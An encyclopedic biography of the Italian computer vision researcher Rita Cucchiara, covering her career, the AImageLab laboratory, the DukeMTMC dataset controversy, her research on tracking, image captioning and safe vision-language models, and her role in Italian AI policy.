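# Rita Cucchiara, computer vision researcher and rector at Modena

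## Education, university posts and honours

Rita Cucchiara (born in Modena in 1965) is an Italian computer engineer who works on computer vision, the use of programs to extract information from images and video. She has spent most of her career at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore), where she built the research laboratory AImageLab. On 1 November 2025 she became rector, the first woman to hold the post in the university's nearly 850-year history, according to focusUnimore's *Rita Cucchiara to Become the Next Rector of Unimore* (2025). From 2018 to 2021 she directed the national AI laboratory of Italy's university consortium for informatics, which brought together 55 universities, and she helped to write the government's AI strategies.

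A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers that doesn't mark where a person ends and the wall behind begins, so a vision program has to work that out. *The Space, the Time and the People* (Cucchiara, 2018), the slides of a prize lecture, describes the task as a series of steps. The program acquires images and cleans them up, then extracts features such as edges, colours and textures. From these it infers whether there is a person in the picture, which pixels belong to that person, and where the person moves from one frame to the next. Neural networks now learn most of the features that engineers used to design by hand, but what the program has to infer from them is much the same.

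The three ranks of Italian academics are, in ascending order, *ricercatore* ("researcher", roughly a US assistant professor), *professore associato* (associate professor) and *professore ordinario* (full professor). The state assigns every academic to a numbered subject sector. Cucchiara's is information processing systems, which in practice means computer engineering.

### Bologna, Ferrara, Modena

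Cucchiara attended the Liceo San Carlo in Modena, a classical lyceum (a secondary school centred on Latin and Greek), and received her diploma in 1983. She then studied electronic engineering at the University of Bologna, graduated with honours in 1989 and stayed on for a doctorate in electronic and computer engineering. In 1991 she studied for a period at University College London. Unimore's *Curriculum Vitae*, an English CV from 2021 or later, lists the school. Unimore's *Rita Cucchiara*, a much fuller Italian CV of March 2025, lists the 1991 London stay.

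Her doctorate dealt with parallel architectures for image processing, which are computers that work on many parts of an image at once. Even simple processing before recognition can require many operations. For example, smoothing an image of 512 by 512 pixels by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours takes about 2.4 million operations. For a camera that delivers 25 images a second, this comes to about 59 million operations a second, a heavy load for an ordinary processor of the early 1990s.

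A few years later, *The GIOTTO system* (Cucchiara, Di Stefano and colleagues, 1997) described a machine that is a good example of this line of work. GIOTTO had an array of processors that all carried out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, an arrangement called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). This suits images because a filter does the same thing to every pixel. The designers wanted the machine to fit into an industrial robot, so they made the array smaller than the images it had to process. Such an array must work through an image piece by piece, and pixels at the edge of one piece need neighbours from the next. GIOTTO's memory system handled images larger than the array, so the programmer did not have to. The team tried the machine out in a robot vision experiment.

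Sources differ on the year of Cucchiara's doctorate. AImageLab's *Rita Cucchiara*, an older staff page, gives October 1992, the most exact date on record. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Rita Cucchiara Curriculum Vitae*, an October 2023 CV on the website of the Italian prime minister's office, and the OECD's *Rita Cucchiara*, a speaker biography, also give 1992. Both CVs at Unimore give 1993. Perhaps she finished in October 1992 and formally received the title the following year, but that is a guess. Her licence to practise as an engineer is dated 1989 in the Italian CV and 1993 in the English one, with no third source to settle the date.

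Her first university post was at Ferrara, where she worked from 1993 to 1998. Unimore's *Rita Cucchiara Appointed as the New Rector of the University of Modena* places her academic career "between the University of Ferrara, the University of Bologna, and Unimore". She trained at Bologna, but none of her CVs lists a chair or lectureship there.

The discrepancy over her rank at Ferrara is more serious. Her 2023 CV lists her as an associate professor there from the start, which is almost certainly a mistake. The later and more detailed CV at Unimore lists her as a *ricercatore* for the whole period, and AImageLab lists her as "Assistant Professor", the usual English translation of that rank, before she became associate professor in Modena.

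She also co-headed a small laboratory for artificial intelligence and computer vision at Ferrara from 1996 to 1998. In 1995 and 1996 she sat on the committee that set the university's entrance tests, and she designed and wrote the software that marked them.

Cucchiara moved to the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in 1998 as associate professor and became full professor in January 2005. She was vice-dean of the engineering faculty in Modena from 2007 or 2008 (her CVs differ) until 2012. Between 2012 and 2014 she sat on the first national committee to decide which computer engineers qualified for a professorship under a new Italian system. From 2023 to 2025 she held a second affiliation, with IIT, an institute of Italy's National Research Council in Pisa. She also sat on the board of the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, a separate institute with the same initials.

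### Teaching

The subject Cucchiara has taught longest is computer architecture, the study of how processors and memory work together. She has taught it to undergraduates at Unimore since 1998, including students of the Military Academy in Modena, and it follows from her doctorate. She had previously taught a course on computer systems at Ferrara from 1993.

Her image processing course for master's students also began in 1998 and was renamed "Computer Vision" in 2004. Since 2019 she has co-taught an English-language successor, "Computer Vision and Cognitive Systems", which moved to a new master's degree in AI engineering in 2023. From 2019 to 2023 she also co-taught a course on AI for cars at MUNER, a joint school of the region's universities and vehicle makers. She took a ten-month sabbatical in the 2023–24 academic year and spent part of it lecturing in Italy and abroad.

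Cucchiara's CV of March 2025 gives the number of doctoral students she has supervised since 1998 as more than 50, including 20 since 2018. Her CV at the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri gives more than 30 as of October 2023. These figures conflict unless the two CVs define supervision differently. The larger one may include students supervised by colleagues in her laboratory, or students she oversaw as coordinator of Unimore's part of a national doctorate in AI. The lower figure is safer to quote. She has also supervised more than 30 holders of research grants, the usual Italian step between a doctorate and a permanent post.

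### Fellowships, prizes and academies

Two of her main honours come from the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), a federation of national scientific societies. Pattern recognition means sorting data, such as faces, handwriting or heartbeats, into meaningful classes. It is an older and broader field than computer vision, much of which developed within it.

The IAPR made Cucchiara a fellow in 2006, the year after she became full professor. The fellowship recognises both research and service to the association, and the statutes limit new fellows to 0.25% of the membership at each two-yearly election. The IAPR newsletter cited her "contributions to pattern recognition for video-surveillance". Three of the other 14 new fellows were chosen partly for service to the association, but her citation mentions only research. The newsletter shows that the 1996 date for the fellowship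 in her English CV at Unimore is a misprint.

The Maria Petrou Prize of 2018 is the more selective of the two, with one winner every two years. It is named after an image processing researcher who was a pioneer for women in the field, and it goes to a living woman whose past work, current research and future promise can serve as a model to others. IAPR's *Call for Nominations for the 2026 Maria Petrou Prize* requires a member of a national society to nominate the candidate and two more to endorse her, at least one of them a woman. A committee then chooses the winner, subject to approval by IAPR's governing board.

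Cucchiara's citation was for "pioneering contributions to tracking and reidentification" and for being a role model to researchers early in their careers. Tracking means following a person or object through a video; re-identification means recognising a person on one camera as someone recorded earlier by another. Her Italian CVs describe the award more vaguely, as recognising outstanding work in pattern recognition and video surveillance, which is closer to the fellowship of 2006. The official text names the particular problems for which her peers valued her. She received the prize in Beijing in August 2018 and gave the lecture whose slides set out the steps from image to inference. She later helped to choose other winners. IAPR's *Standing Committees* lists her as chair of the prize committee in 2021–22 and as an ordinary member before and after.

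In 2019 she became a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Candidates cannot apply directly. According to ELLIS's *Fellows*, only directors of the network's programmes and local units may nominate them, and the fellows who assess a candidate must work in a different country from the candidate and have a different nationality. They consider publications at leading conferences, citations and international awards. Fellows' duties include supervising doctoral students and choosing further fellows. The English CV dates her fellowship to 2000, which is impossible because ELLIS began in 2018.

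Two academies have also elected her. She became an ordinary member of the national academy of sciences, letters and arts in Modena in 2022, and joined ItaTec, the Italian academy of engineering and technology, in 2024. ItaTec was founded in 2022. When the University of Trieste announced the election of one of its own professors, it said the academy had 122 members and was still waiting for official recognition. Politecnico di Milano's *Two DICA faculty members among the newly elected members of ITATEC* describes the academy's purpose as giving independent assessments and advice to policymakers and the public.

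Her smaller distinctions include UNICEF Italy's Golden Spider for scientific research (2019) and the Vignola Foundation's Golden Cherry (2022). She and two colleagues also won the SALICON contest at a 2017 vision conference. She has received several best-paper awards and appeared on press lists of notable women for 2018.

### Citation figures

Her CVs also list an h-index, a measure that the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 to combine how much a researcher publishes with how often others cite that work. It is the largest number *h* for which *h* of the researcher's publications have at least *h* citations each. Someone with five papers that have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations each but fewer than five have at least five.

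| Date | Database | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or later (English CV) | Google Scholar | 20,399 | 59 |
| October 2023 | Google Scholar | more than 25,700 | 64 |
| March 2025 | Google Scholar | more than 31,000 | 71 |
| March 2025 | Scopus | more than 17,000 | 53 |
| November 2025 | Google Scholar | more than 33,000 | 77 |

The two figures for March 2025 differ because the databases count citations from different sources. Google Scholar counts citations from scholarly writing across the web, including preprints, theses and reports. Scopus, which belongs to the publisher Elsevier, counts citations only from a selected set of journals, conference proceedings and books. Google Scholar finds many more citations in computer vision because researchers in the field post most papers as preprints.

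The gap between her Google Scholar and Scopus h-indexes is about what one would expect. As a rule of thumb, the h-index grows with the square root of total citations. Google Scholar lists roughly 1.8 times as many citations as Scopus, and dividing her Google Scholar h-index of 71 by the square root of 1.8 (about 1.35) gives 53. There is therefore no sign that a handful of papers does unusually well in one database. Scinapse's *Rita Cucchiara* lists 13,800 citations and an h-index of 50. Any of these numbers is usable if given with its database and date, but comparing her Google Scholar figure with a colleague's Scopus figure would be meaningless.

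Cucchiara's CV of October 2023 lists more than 400 international papers, and that of March 2025 lists more than 600. Even the head of a large laboratory is unlikely to publish 200 new papers in seventeen months, so the two totals probably include different kinds of publication. Her citations are spread unevenly across her papers. When Google Scholar listed 20,399 citations of her work, 243 of her publications had ten or more. Scopus lists only four citations of the GIOTTO paper.

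## AImageLab, its people and its research

Cucchiara has done most of her research at AImageLab (formerly ImageLab), the computer vision and AI laboratory in Unimore's "Enzo Ferrari" engineering department. AImageLab's *Research Areas* lists her as its founder in 1999, one year after she moved to Modena. The laboratory's staff page gives the starting year as 1998, and her March 2025 CV lists her as head from 2000. Perhaps a small group formed when she arrived and became a formal laboratory a little later.

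### Size and funding

AImageLab had more than 60 researchers, teachers and students in March 2025, according to Cucchiara's CV. The staff page, which already lists her as both rector and head of the laboratory, has 70 names: 45 doctoral students, 14 professors or researchers, seven research fellows, two secretaries and two outside collaborators.

Public research grants and contracts with companies fund the laboratory and pay its research fellows. Security projects funded some of the early work. Cucchiara coordinated BESAFE, a project with Israel under NATO's "Science for Peace" programme (2007–09), and THIS, a European project (2009–11). More recent grants come from the EU, the Italian research ministry and Italy's share of the EU recovery funds, for subjects ranging from medical robots to historical documents. In 2025 the laboratory successfully applied to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing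 body, for the largest scale of access to its machines.

On 13 March 2026 the laboratory got new premises in the UniMORE AI Center at the Modena technology park. It shares the building with AIRI, Unimore's interdepartmental AI centre, which also works with industry. Unimore puts the investment at more than €3 million. According to Reggionline, a local news site, the regional government contributed €2 million and the project dates from 2019.

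### Collaborators

Andrea Prati and Costantino Grana were two of Cucchiara's earliest collaborators in Modena. They worked with her on *Detecting Moving Objects, Ghosts, and Shadows in Video Streams* (2003), which is about finding moving objects in video from a fixed camera by comparing each frame with a stored background. This comparison also picks up shadows, as well as false objects called "ghosts", such as the one left where a parked car has driven off. The method rejects shadows because they darken a surface without changing its colour much.

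In 2008, Prati also published work with Cucchiara and Simone Calderara on giving a person the same label across several cameras. Prati is no longer listed on the staff page. Grana is now a full professor and has moved towards medical imaging. His recent paper with Cucchiara, accepted at a 2025 conference, is about AI models that must work when one kind of input, such as the image or the sound, is missing.

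Calderara, also a full professor, has stayed closest to the tracking work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper with Cucchiara on whether a tracker should specialise for different scenes, and several on continual learning, or training a network on new material so that it keeps what it learned before. By July 2026 Calderara was also director of AIRI, according to AImageLab's *UNIMORE meets OpenAI in collaboration with CRUI* (2026).

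Roberto Vezzani, an associate professor, has recently worked with her on rebuilding cars in 3D from a few photographs. Lorenzo Baraldi and Marcella Cornia, both associate professors, are her main partners in research that combines images with language. Cornia also works on predicting where people look in a picture. Two different people named Lorenzo Baraldi appear in the group's papers, and some papers list both.

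### Companies

Ferrari and Unimore ran a joint laboratory called RedVision from 2018 to 2020, with Cucchiara in charge. It applied computer vision to the people inside a car.

The link with Nvidia, which makes the processors that most neural networks run on, began in January 2020. Nvidia's partner was CINI, the national informatics consortium, whose AI laboratory Cucchiara then directed. CINI valued the agreement at €2 million over three years and placed the first Italian hub at AImageLab. Unimore lists Cucchiara as director of the Nvidia centre in Modena from 2020 to 2023. She led both the national body that made the agreement and the local laboratory that first benefited from it, although the agreement was meant to give researchers across Italy access to the technology.

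The 2016 award from Facebook AI Research that her CV lists among her prizes was in practice a gift of equipment. Facebook (2016) announced that it would donate 25 servers with graphics processors to European research institutions, and AImageLab's *Facebook AI Research Partnership* (2016) reported that the laboratory was one of 15 chosen to receive one. The laboratory won its server in a competition, and the equipment was useful because training neural networks was already expensive.

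Most of the other clients are companies from the region or suppliers to its industries. They include Tetra Pak (ergonomics), the tile maker Florim (finding defects) and the financial consultancy Prometeia, on whose board Cucchiara has sat since 2021. *Where Research meets Industry* (Cucchiara, Baraldi and colleagues, 2023) describes some of the results. One patented system, which tile designers use, produces new designs from a single real ceramic tile, so that a floor need not repeat the same pattern. For online fashion shops, the laboratory built a program that changes the clothes on a person in a photograph, and a data set of more than 50,000 pairs of images, each showing a garment and a model wearing it.

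Another system classifies customers' movements at self-checkout tills and checks whether the object in front of the camera matches the bar code, which catches both theft and honest mistakes. GoatAI, a start-up from the laboratory that Cucchiara co-founded, makes a camera that reports people's positions and actions but anonymises the video.

### The Duke data set

Cucchiara's most cited paper is *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera et al., 2016), with 1,874 citations according to Academic Influence, a website that ranks scholars. It was meant to make multi-camera trackers comparable, which follow many people at once through a network of cameras, even when no camera sees them. Ergys Ristani, Roger Zou and Carlo Tomasi worked on the paper at Duke University in North Carolina, and Francesco Solera and Cucchiara in Modena.

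The data set, DukeMTMC, came from eight fixed cameras on the Duke campus. Each recorded 85 minutes of high-definition video at 60 frames a second, at times when students were walking between lectures. The footage has more than two million frames and shows 2,834 people, compared with a total of 858 in the 14 earlier data sets in the paper's comparison. Five annotators took a year to mark where people walked and to link each person's appearances across cameras. They marked nearly 100,000 points by hand, and software filled in the frames between.

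The number of people is uncertain. Adam Harvey, a researcher who studies how surveillance data sets spread, found only 1,812 in the file of correct answers and used a round 2,000 instead. Makers of such tests often withhold some answers so that nobody can train on them, which might explain the gap.

#### How IDF1 works

The paper also introduced IDF1, a score for how well a tracker identifies who is where. The older standard score, MOTA, adds up missed people, false detections and switches of identity, divides the total by the number of true detections, and subtracts the result from 1. It counts every switch equally, although a switch is a bigger mistake the longer the wrong label lasts.

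IDF1 begins by pairing real people with the tracker's identities. Each person gets at most one identity for the whole recording, and each identity at most one person. Of all possible pairings, the scoring program uses the one that leaves the fewest mismatched frames, so the tracker gets the benefit of the doubt. Then

IDF1 = 2·IDTP / (2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

where:

- **IDTP** (identity true positives) is the number of detections in which a person and the paired identity are in the same place;
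- **IDFP** (identity false positives) is the number of the tracker's detections that match no correctly paired person;
- **IDFN** (identity false negatives) is the number of a person's true appearances that the paired identity does not cover.

Suppose one person is visible for 100 frames. The tracker detects the person in every frame but labels the person A in 60 frames and B in 40. The best pairing is with A, so IDTP is 60. The 40 frames labelled B count twice, as appearances that A missed (IDFN = 40) and as detections of B, an identity with no matching person (IDFP = 40). The score is 120 / (120 + 40 + 40) = 0.60.

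The same tracker's MOTA score would depend heavily on the order of the labels. If the 60 frames labeled A come before the 40 labeled B, there is one switch and MOTA is 0.99. If the labels alternate as often as possible, there are 80 switches and MOTA falls to 0.20. IDF1 is 0.60 in both cases because the tracker identifies the person correctly in 60 frames.

IDF1 also misses some errors. A tracker that splits the other 40 frames between two false identities, B and C, still gets 0.60, although its output is more confused. Ristani and colleagues still recommended older measures like MOTA to engineers who want to find the source of an error, and their own IDF1 to users who need to know where a given person is.

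The paper's own tracker had an IDF1 of about 0.46 to 0.75 on single cameras and 0.43 across all eight, which showed how hard the task was in 2016. Tracking researchers still report IDF1, which has stayed in use longer than the data set. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) cites the paper that introduced the score.

#### Why Duke withdrew it

Duke took down the data set's website on 25 April 2019, after press reports led its institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects, to investigate. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and releasing the data only to researchers who asked. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

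Tomasi apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the same newspaper. Tomasi admitted failing to consult the board at critical points and wrote, "I take full responsibility for my mistakes". The team had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody had asked. Ristani had also told the *Financial Times* about the posters. But posters don't establish consent, since someone hurrying to a lecture may not read them, and few readers in 2014 could have guessed where the video would end up.

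Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* traced the data set's users, who included the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk, and two Chinese military academies. All four companies had reportedly supplied technology to police who monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace counted 143 research citations from China, almost half of those they could verify, and 57 from the United States. Their objection was not limited to Chinese users. American and European users included Microsoft and the US Department of Homeland Security, and Harvey argued that all these uses fit the data set's original purpose.

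Tomasi answered part of this in the letter, writing that the group had never worked on facial recognition and wanted to study how things move in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". The first point is fair, because re-identification, the main use of the data, matches people by their whole appearance and doesn't need a name or a clear face. The second is harder to reconcile with the paper, which opens with an example of airport police following a suspect and lists security and surveillance among the uses for its score. The US Army Research Office was one of the paper's two funders.

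Duke's researchers were responsible for the filming and for breaking the protocol. The cameras were on their campus, the approval came from their board and the website was theirs. Nothing in the record shows that Cucchiara or Solera took part in the recording or knew its terms. They co-authored the paper that presented the data set and offered it to other researchers, and that paper doesn't mention consent or ethical approval. Such omissions were common in computer vision in 2016, but as co-authors they could have asked about both.

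Other researchers kept using the data after its withdrawal because they already had copies and had made new data sets from them, as Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, pointed out. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reported that at least 135 papers had used the data set since its withdrawal.

Cucchiara's group and outside partners then used a video game to build a large collection of artificial street scenes, which *MOTSynth* (2021) presents as a replacement for footage of real pedestrians. The paper gives privacy as one reason and mentions the withdrawal of DukeMTMC. Artificial scenes also come with perfect annotations, because the computer determines where each person appears. *Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious* (2023) found the results promising but noted that trackers trained on MOTSynth still needed some real footage to compete with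 the best.

### Describing images

The laboratory's best-known work on images and language is a program that writes one-sentence captions for pictures. Cornia, Stefanini and colleagues, including Cucchiara, described it in *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning* (2020). It is now of historical interest as an example of what researchers had to build by hand before large language models.

A separate network first finds the regions of the picture that contain objects and turns each into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then relates the regions through attention. For each region, it computes how relevant the others are and mixes in their information accordingly. The transformer's encoder does this in several layers, and its decoder uses the result to write the caption word by word.

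The "memory" in the title solves a problem with attention. Attention can combine a region showing a man with one showing a ball, but neither region contains the idea of a game. The designers therefore added extra entries to the list of things each region can attend to. The network learns these entries in training, rather than taking them from the picture, and uses them to store what tends to go together.

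The "mesh" is the set of connections between encoder and decoder. In an ordinary transformer, the decoder uses only the output of the encoder's last layer. Here every decoder layer uses the output of all encoder layers, and learned weights between 0 and 1 set how much each contributes. The caption can then draw on both simple relations from the early layers and more complex ones from the later layers.

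The system scored 131.2 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five human captions each. The score, called CIDEr, compares a caption's wording with the human captions and gives more weight to rarer words. The result was a record, though only slightly above the 129.8 of the best earlier single model in the comparison. The system also took first place on the public leaderboard.

Systems like this learned to write from COCO's captions alone, so they did poorly with things that COCO doesn't show. Within a few years, models trained on millions of images and texts from the web outperformed them. The usual design now connects an image encoder to a large language model, which adds vocabulary and general knowledge and can answer questions as well as write captions. AImageLab has also moved to this design. Its recent papers include a survey of such models (2024), a comparison of language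 models and image encoders within one design (2025), and work on stopping the models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture.

### Keeping unsafe content out

Many of these models, and many image generators, contain a version of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its description similar numerical representations. Its training data came from the web and included violent and sexual material, so CLIP can also match images and text of that kind, as can systems built on it.

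In *Safe-CLIP* (2024), Samuele Poppi, Tobia Poppi and colleagues, including Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara, tried to remove this ability. They needed unsafe content paired with harmless equivalents, so they trained a language model to rewrite ordinary COCO captions as unsafe ones and used an image generator to illustrate the results. This produced more than 150,000 sets, each containing a safe image, its caption and an unsafe version of both.

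They then retrained CLIP to place unsafe texts and images where their safe counterparts lie, so that a request for a violent scene would lead to a peaceful one. They also tried to keep safe texts and images where the original CLIP put them, because systems built on CLIP rely on those positions. The team tested the new version on image search, text-to-image generation and image description. Unsafe inputs led to unsafe outputs less often than with the original, but still did in some cases. Developers can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

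With this approach, however, a model places a violent picture next to a peaceful one and can no longer tell them apart, so it is of little use for filtering content or warning users. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), which Tobia Poppi, Baraldi and Cucchiara wrote with two colleagues from Amsterdam, addresses this problem with a model that keeps its knowledge of unsafe content but stores it separately.

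It does so in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with general things near the centre and specific ones further out. The model learns to put safe content closer to the centre and unsafe content beyond it. A position far from the centre is therefore a warning sign, and a search program can move an unsafe query inwards until it finds a safe alternative. It can also leave the query unchanged, for example when a moderator has to find unsafe material. In the paper's tests, the model redirected unsafe queries to safe content more reliably than Safe-CLIP while also recognising unsafe content.

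Both models depend on their makers' definition of unsafe content, which they learned largely from artificial examples. They cannot stop someone who wants unsafe output, since the original CLIP remains freely available. They are more useful to a developer who wants a system to avoid such output by default.

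## Work for Italian and European AI organisations

Before she worked on national AI policy, Cucchiara was president of CVPL, the association of Italian researchers in computer vision, pattern recognition and machine learning. CVPL dates from 1983 and is the Italian member society of the IAPR. Her March 2025 CV at Unimore lists her as president from 2015 to 2018, although a Unimore speaker biography gives 2016 as the start. During her term she was a programme chair of ICCV 2017 in Venice, one of the field's three main conferences. ICCV is not a CVPL event, and her CVs mention no particular change that she made at the association.

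CVPL covers only part of AI. Italy also had AIxIA, a general AI association dating from 1988, and a separate association for computational linguistics. The next organisation Cucchiara led tried to connect all these groups.

### The national AI laboratory

CINI set up AIIS in June 2018 and presented it in Rome on 4 July, with Cucchiara as director and Marco Gori of the University of Siena as her deputy. AIIS is a network of existing research groups. Each local group forms a "node", and its members keep their jobs and laboratories. The Modena node began with 20 people from four departments, according to a CINI presentation.

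The founders thought Italian AI research was good but scattered. The Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento and a member of AIIS, announced the launch in *600 Researchers together for the new CINI National Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The announcement compares AI to the spread of electricity in the nineteenth century and describes the new laboratory as a way to join up the work of universities and research centres. Cucchiara commented that intelligent systems are a product of human intelligence and added, "We want it to be Italian too."

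The link to the prime minister's office was through the DIS, the department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services. *AI for Future Italy* (2020), by Cucchiara, Giannotti and colleagues, explains that the DIS endorsed the laboratory from the start because AI has military uses and the state wanted help protecting Italian AI systems that mattered to national security. AIIS remained part of CINI, and CINI's accounts of the endorsement don't mention any money from the DIS.

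The laboratory grew quickly. CNR (2019), a presentation from Italy's National Research Council, gives the count for February 2019. CINI's later profile, *Il Laboratorio Nazionale Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems*, gives the last count from Cucchiara's time as director.

| Date | Size of the network | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 40 universities and research centres | more than 600 | FBK |
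| February 2019 | 50 nodes | 830 | CNR |
| Early 2020 | 55 nodes in 47 universities and research institutions | more than 1,090 | Cucchiara and colleagues |
| Late 2020 or 2021 | 56 nodes | more than 1,100 | CINI |

Cucchiara's CV lists AIIS as having 55 universities and more than 1,000 members. The membership figure is right, but 55 is almost certainly the number of nodes. AIIS had 47 institutions in early 2020, and three of them were not universities, so at most 44 were. CINI as a whole had only 49 member universities in July 2021, according to CINI's *Consorzio Interuniversitario Nazionale per l'informatica* (2021).

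#### What AIIS did under Cucchiara

AIIS's most visible activity was Ital-IA, a conference where researchers, companies and public bodies could see each other's work. According to Blitz quotidiano's *Ital-IA, a che punto siamo con l'intelligenza artificiale in Italia*, AIIS organised the first one with Confindustria, the main employers' federation, in Rome on 18 and 19 March 2019. More than 650 people attended and presented some 400 projects. Cucchiara told Blitz quotidiano that 40% of these came from companies or from work with companies. Her figure could include projects by companies alone, whereas the AIIS paper of 2020 describes 39% as joint work by industrial and academic researchers.

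AIIS also surveyed its nodes and found more than 600 applied AI projects, over 270 of them active in 2020. Industry paid for 15%, the EU and other international bodies for 35%, and Italian public funds for the rest. The government later relied on these surveys for basic facts about the field, including the share of women among AIIS members (19.6%).

The laboratory helped the research ministry and the CNR set up a national doctorate in AI, which started in 2021 with 200 scholarships and a budget of €16 million. It also took part in three of the four European networks of AI centres that the EU chose to fund in 2020.

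*AI for Future Italy*, which Cucchiara edited with Fosca Giannotti, Daniele Nardi and Roberto Navigli, was the laboratory's attempt to influence policy directly. Its six recommendations include a coordination centre in the prime minister's office, a research programme lasting until 2030, and new permanent posts for young researchers. The most ambitious was a national AI institute, INIA. The editors modelled it on the INFN, the nuclear physics institute that four universities founded in 1951 and that now has sites all over Italy. INIA would have turned up to 20 existing laboratories into "national labs", attached smaller groups to them as "sections", and added one or a few centres with large computers.

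They argued that the institute should be spread out because the expertise was already in more than fifty places and a single new site would waste it. They also wanted Italy to have its own AI systems, because a foreign supplier or its government could cut off access to imported ones. At the presentation in July 2020, Cucchiara linked the plan to the pandemic. In CINI's *Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia Futura* (2020), she argued that the crisis made scientific autonomy and "technological sovereignty" more urgent, for Italy together with Europe.

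The plan has weaknesses. The editors quoted the budgets of the French and German strategies (€1.5 billion and €3 billion) but did not estimate the cost of their own. They complained that earlier Italian projects had too many partners to achieve anything concrete, but an institute with 20 laboratories and no fixed number of sections runs the same risk. They also proposed their own laboratory, AIIS, to coordinate Italian AI researchers and represent them on the government's scientific board. AIIS was the obvious candidate because of its size, but it was not a neutral adviser on this question.

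Nardi, a professor at Sapienza University in Rome, succeeded Cucchiara as director in July 2021. CINI (2024) announced Carlo Sansone of the University of Naples Federico II as the next director, for 2024–27. Ital-IA also continued after Cucchiara's directorship, with an edition in Naples in May 2024.

### Government strategies

Cucchiara sat on four government groups that wrote about AI between 2018 and 2024. Their papers don't show who proposed what, so none of the ideas below can safely be attributed to her. But some can be traced from one paper to the next.

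#### The ministry's experts, 2018–2020

The economic development ministry (MISE) appointed 30 experts at the end of 2018, and its *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019) lists Cucchiara as an ordinary member of the group. The experts met six times between January and May 2019 and finished their text that July.

The experts proposed adding applied AI courses to every programme at the *istituti tecnici superiori*, Italy's higher technical colleges. They also proposed a central AI institute with joint laboratories at perhaps ten universities, and a separate body to turn the institute's results into products for companies. Ministries would coordinate their AI policies in a "control room".

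The text did not bind the government, but in a later draft strategy the Italian government called it the "conceptual horizon" of national policy. A government strategy followed in September 2020, and the college courses reappeared in the 2021 programme. Italy eventually opened an AI institute, AI4I in Turin, but it concentrates on industry, which is closer to the second half of the ministry experts' plan than to the research network AIIS had asked for.

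#### The National Research Programme, 2021–2027

Cucchiara coordinated the panel of AI experts for the National Research Programme, through which Italy's research ministry sets priorities for public research, in 2020 and 2021, according to her CV. An OECD speaker biography from Unimore also describes her as responsible for the group.

The programme made AI a central subject within an area called "computing, industry and space". This area copies a grouping in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and presumably makes it easier for Italian groups to seek national and European money for the same projects. CINI reports that the programme cites *AI for Future Italy*, which the coordinator of the AI panel had edited. This overlap was perhaps hard to avoid, since most of the country's AI researchers were members of AIIS.

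#### The Strategic Programme of 2021

Three Italian ministries jointly published the *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (Governo Italiano, 2021) in November 2021. The programme thanks nine people for drafting it, including Cucchiara and Giannotti. It has 24 policies for research, training and the use of AI by companies and public bodies.

Several resemble proposals in the AIIS paper of the year before:

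- Italian research chairs in AI, each with its own funds;
- a national platform for data and software;
- competitions on set problems, with measurable results.

The programme also describes the weaknesses of Italian research in nearly the same terms as the AIIS paper, citing too little scale, critical mass and work across disciplines, so its drafters probably worked from that paper. The description also shows that the government still saw fragmentation as a serious problem three years after CINI founded AIIS.

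The AIIS paper reports more than 200 AI *courses* at 50 universities, including only four specialised master's degrees. This figure seems to have changed when it was reused in the government programme, which lists more than 200 *curricula* at about 50 universities. That many curricula would include far more than 200 courses.

One policy close to Cucchiara's own research was to create a large annotated collection of satellite images of towns and countryside, for training vision programs to improve public services. She may or may not have suggested it, since at least one other drafter, Barbara Caputo, also works on computer vision.

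The policy with the clearest result was a "hub and spoke" structure for research, in which a central body manages the money and universities and institutes do the work. The FAIR Foundation, which has funded much Italian AI research since 2022, uses this structure.

#### The 2024–2026 strategy

The most recent of the four groups was a committee coordinated by Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of AIxIA. The government's digital agency, AgID (2023), named Cucchiara as a member, along with the CNR's president, Maria Chiara Carrozza, and Paolo Benanti, an adviser to Pope Francis on AI. Her CV lists her as a co-drafter of Italy's AI strategy for 2024-2026, whose full text came out on 22 July 2024 (AgID, *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026*, 2024).

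The Italian government's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* proposes a national register of data sets and models, so that developers can find and reuse them, and a foundation to carry out the strategy and monitor the results. The ministry's experts had asked for a similar body, a control room, in 2019, and AIIS had asked for a coordination centre in 2020, which suggests that the earlier requests had not achieved much.

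The committee's other task was to support the government on national AI legislation. A bill was already before the Senate when the strategy came out, and parliament passed it in September 2025. The law makes the prime minister's office responsible for preparing and updating the national AI strategy. This meets part of what AIIS had wanted, but the law does not include the scientific board.

### ELLIS and European projects

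ELLIS connects European machine learning researchers through local units, which bring together strong groups in one place, and programmes, which link people in different countries who work on the same subject. It also has a doctoral programme whose students usually have supervisors in two countries.

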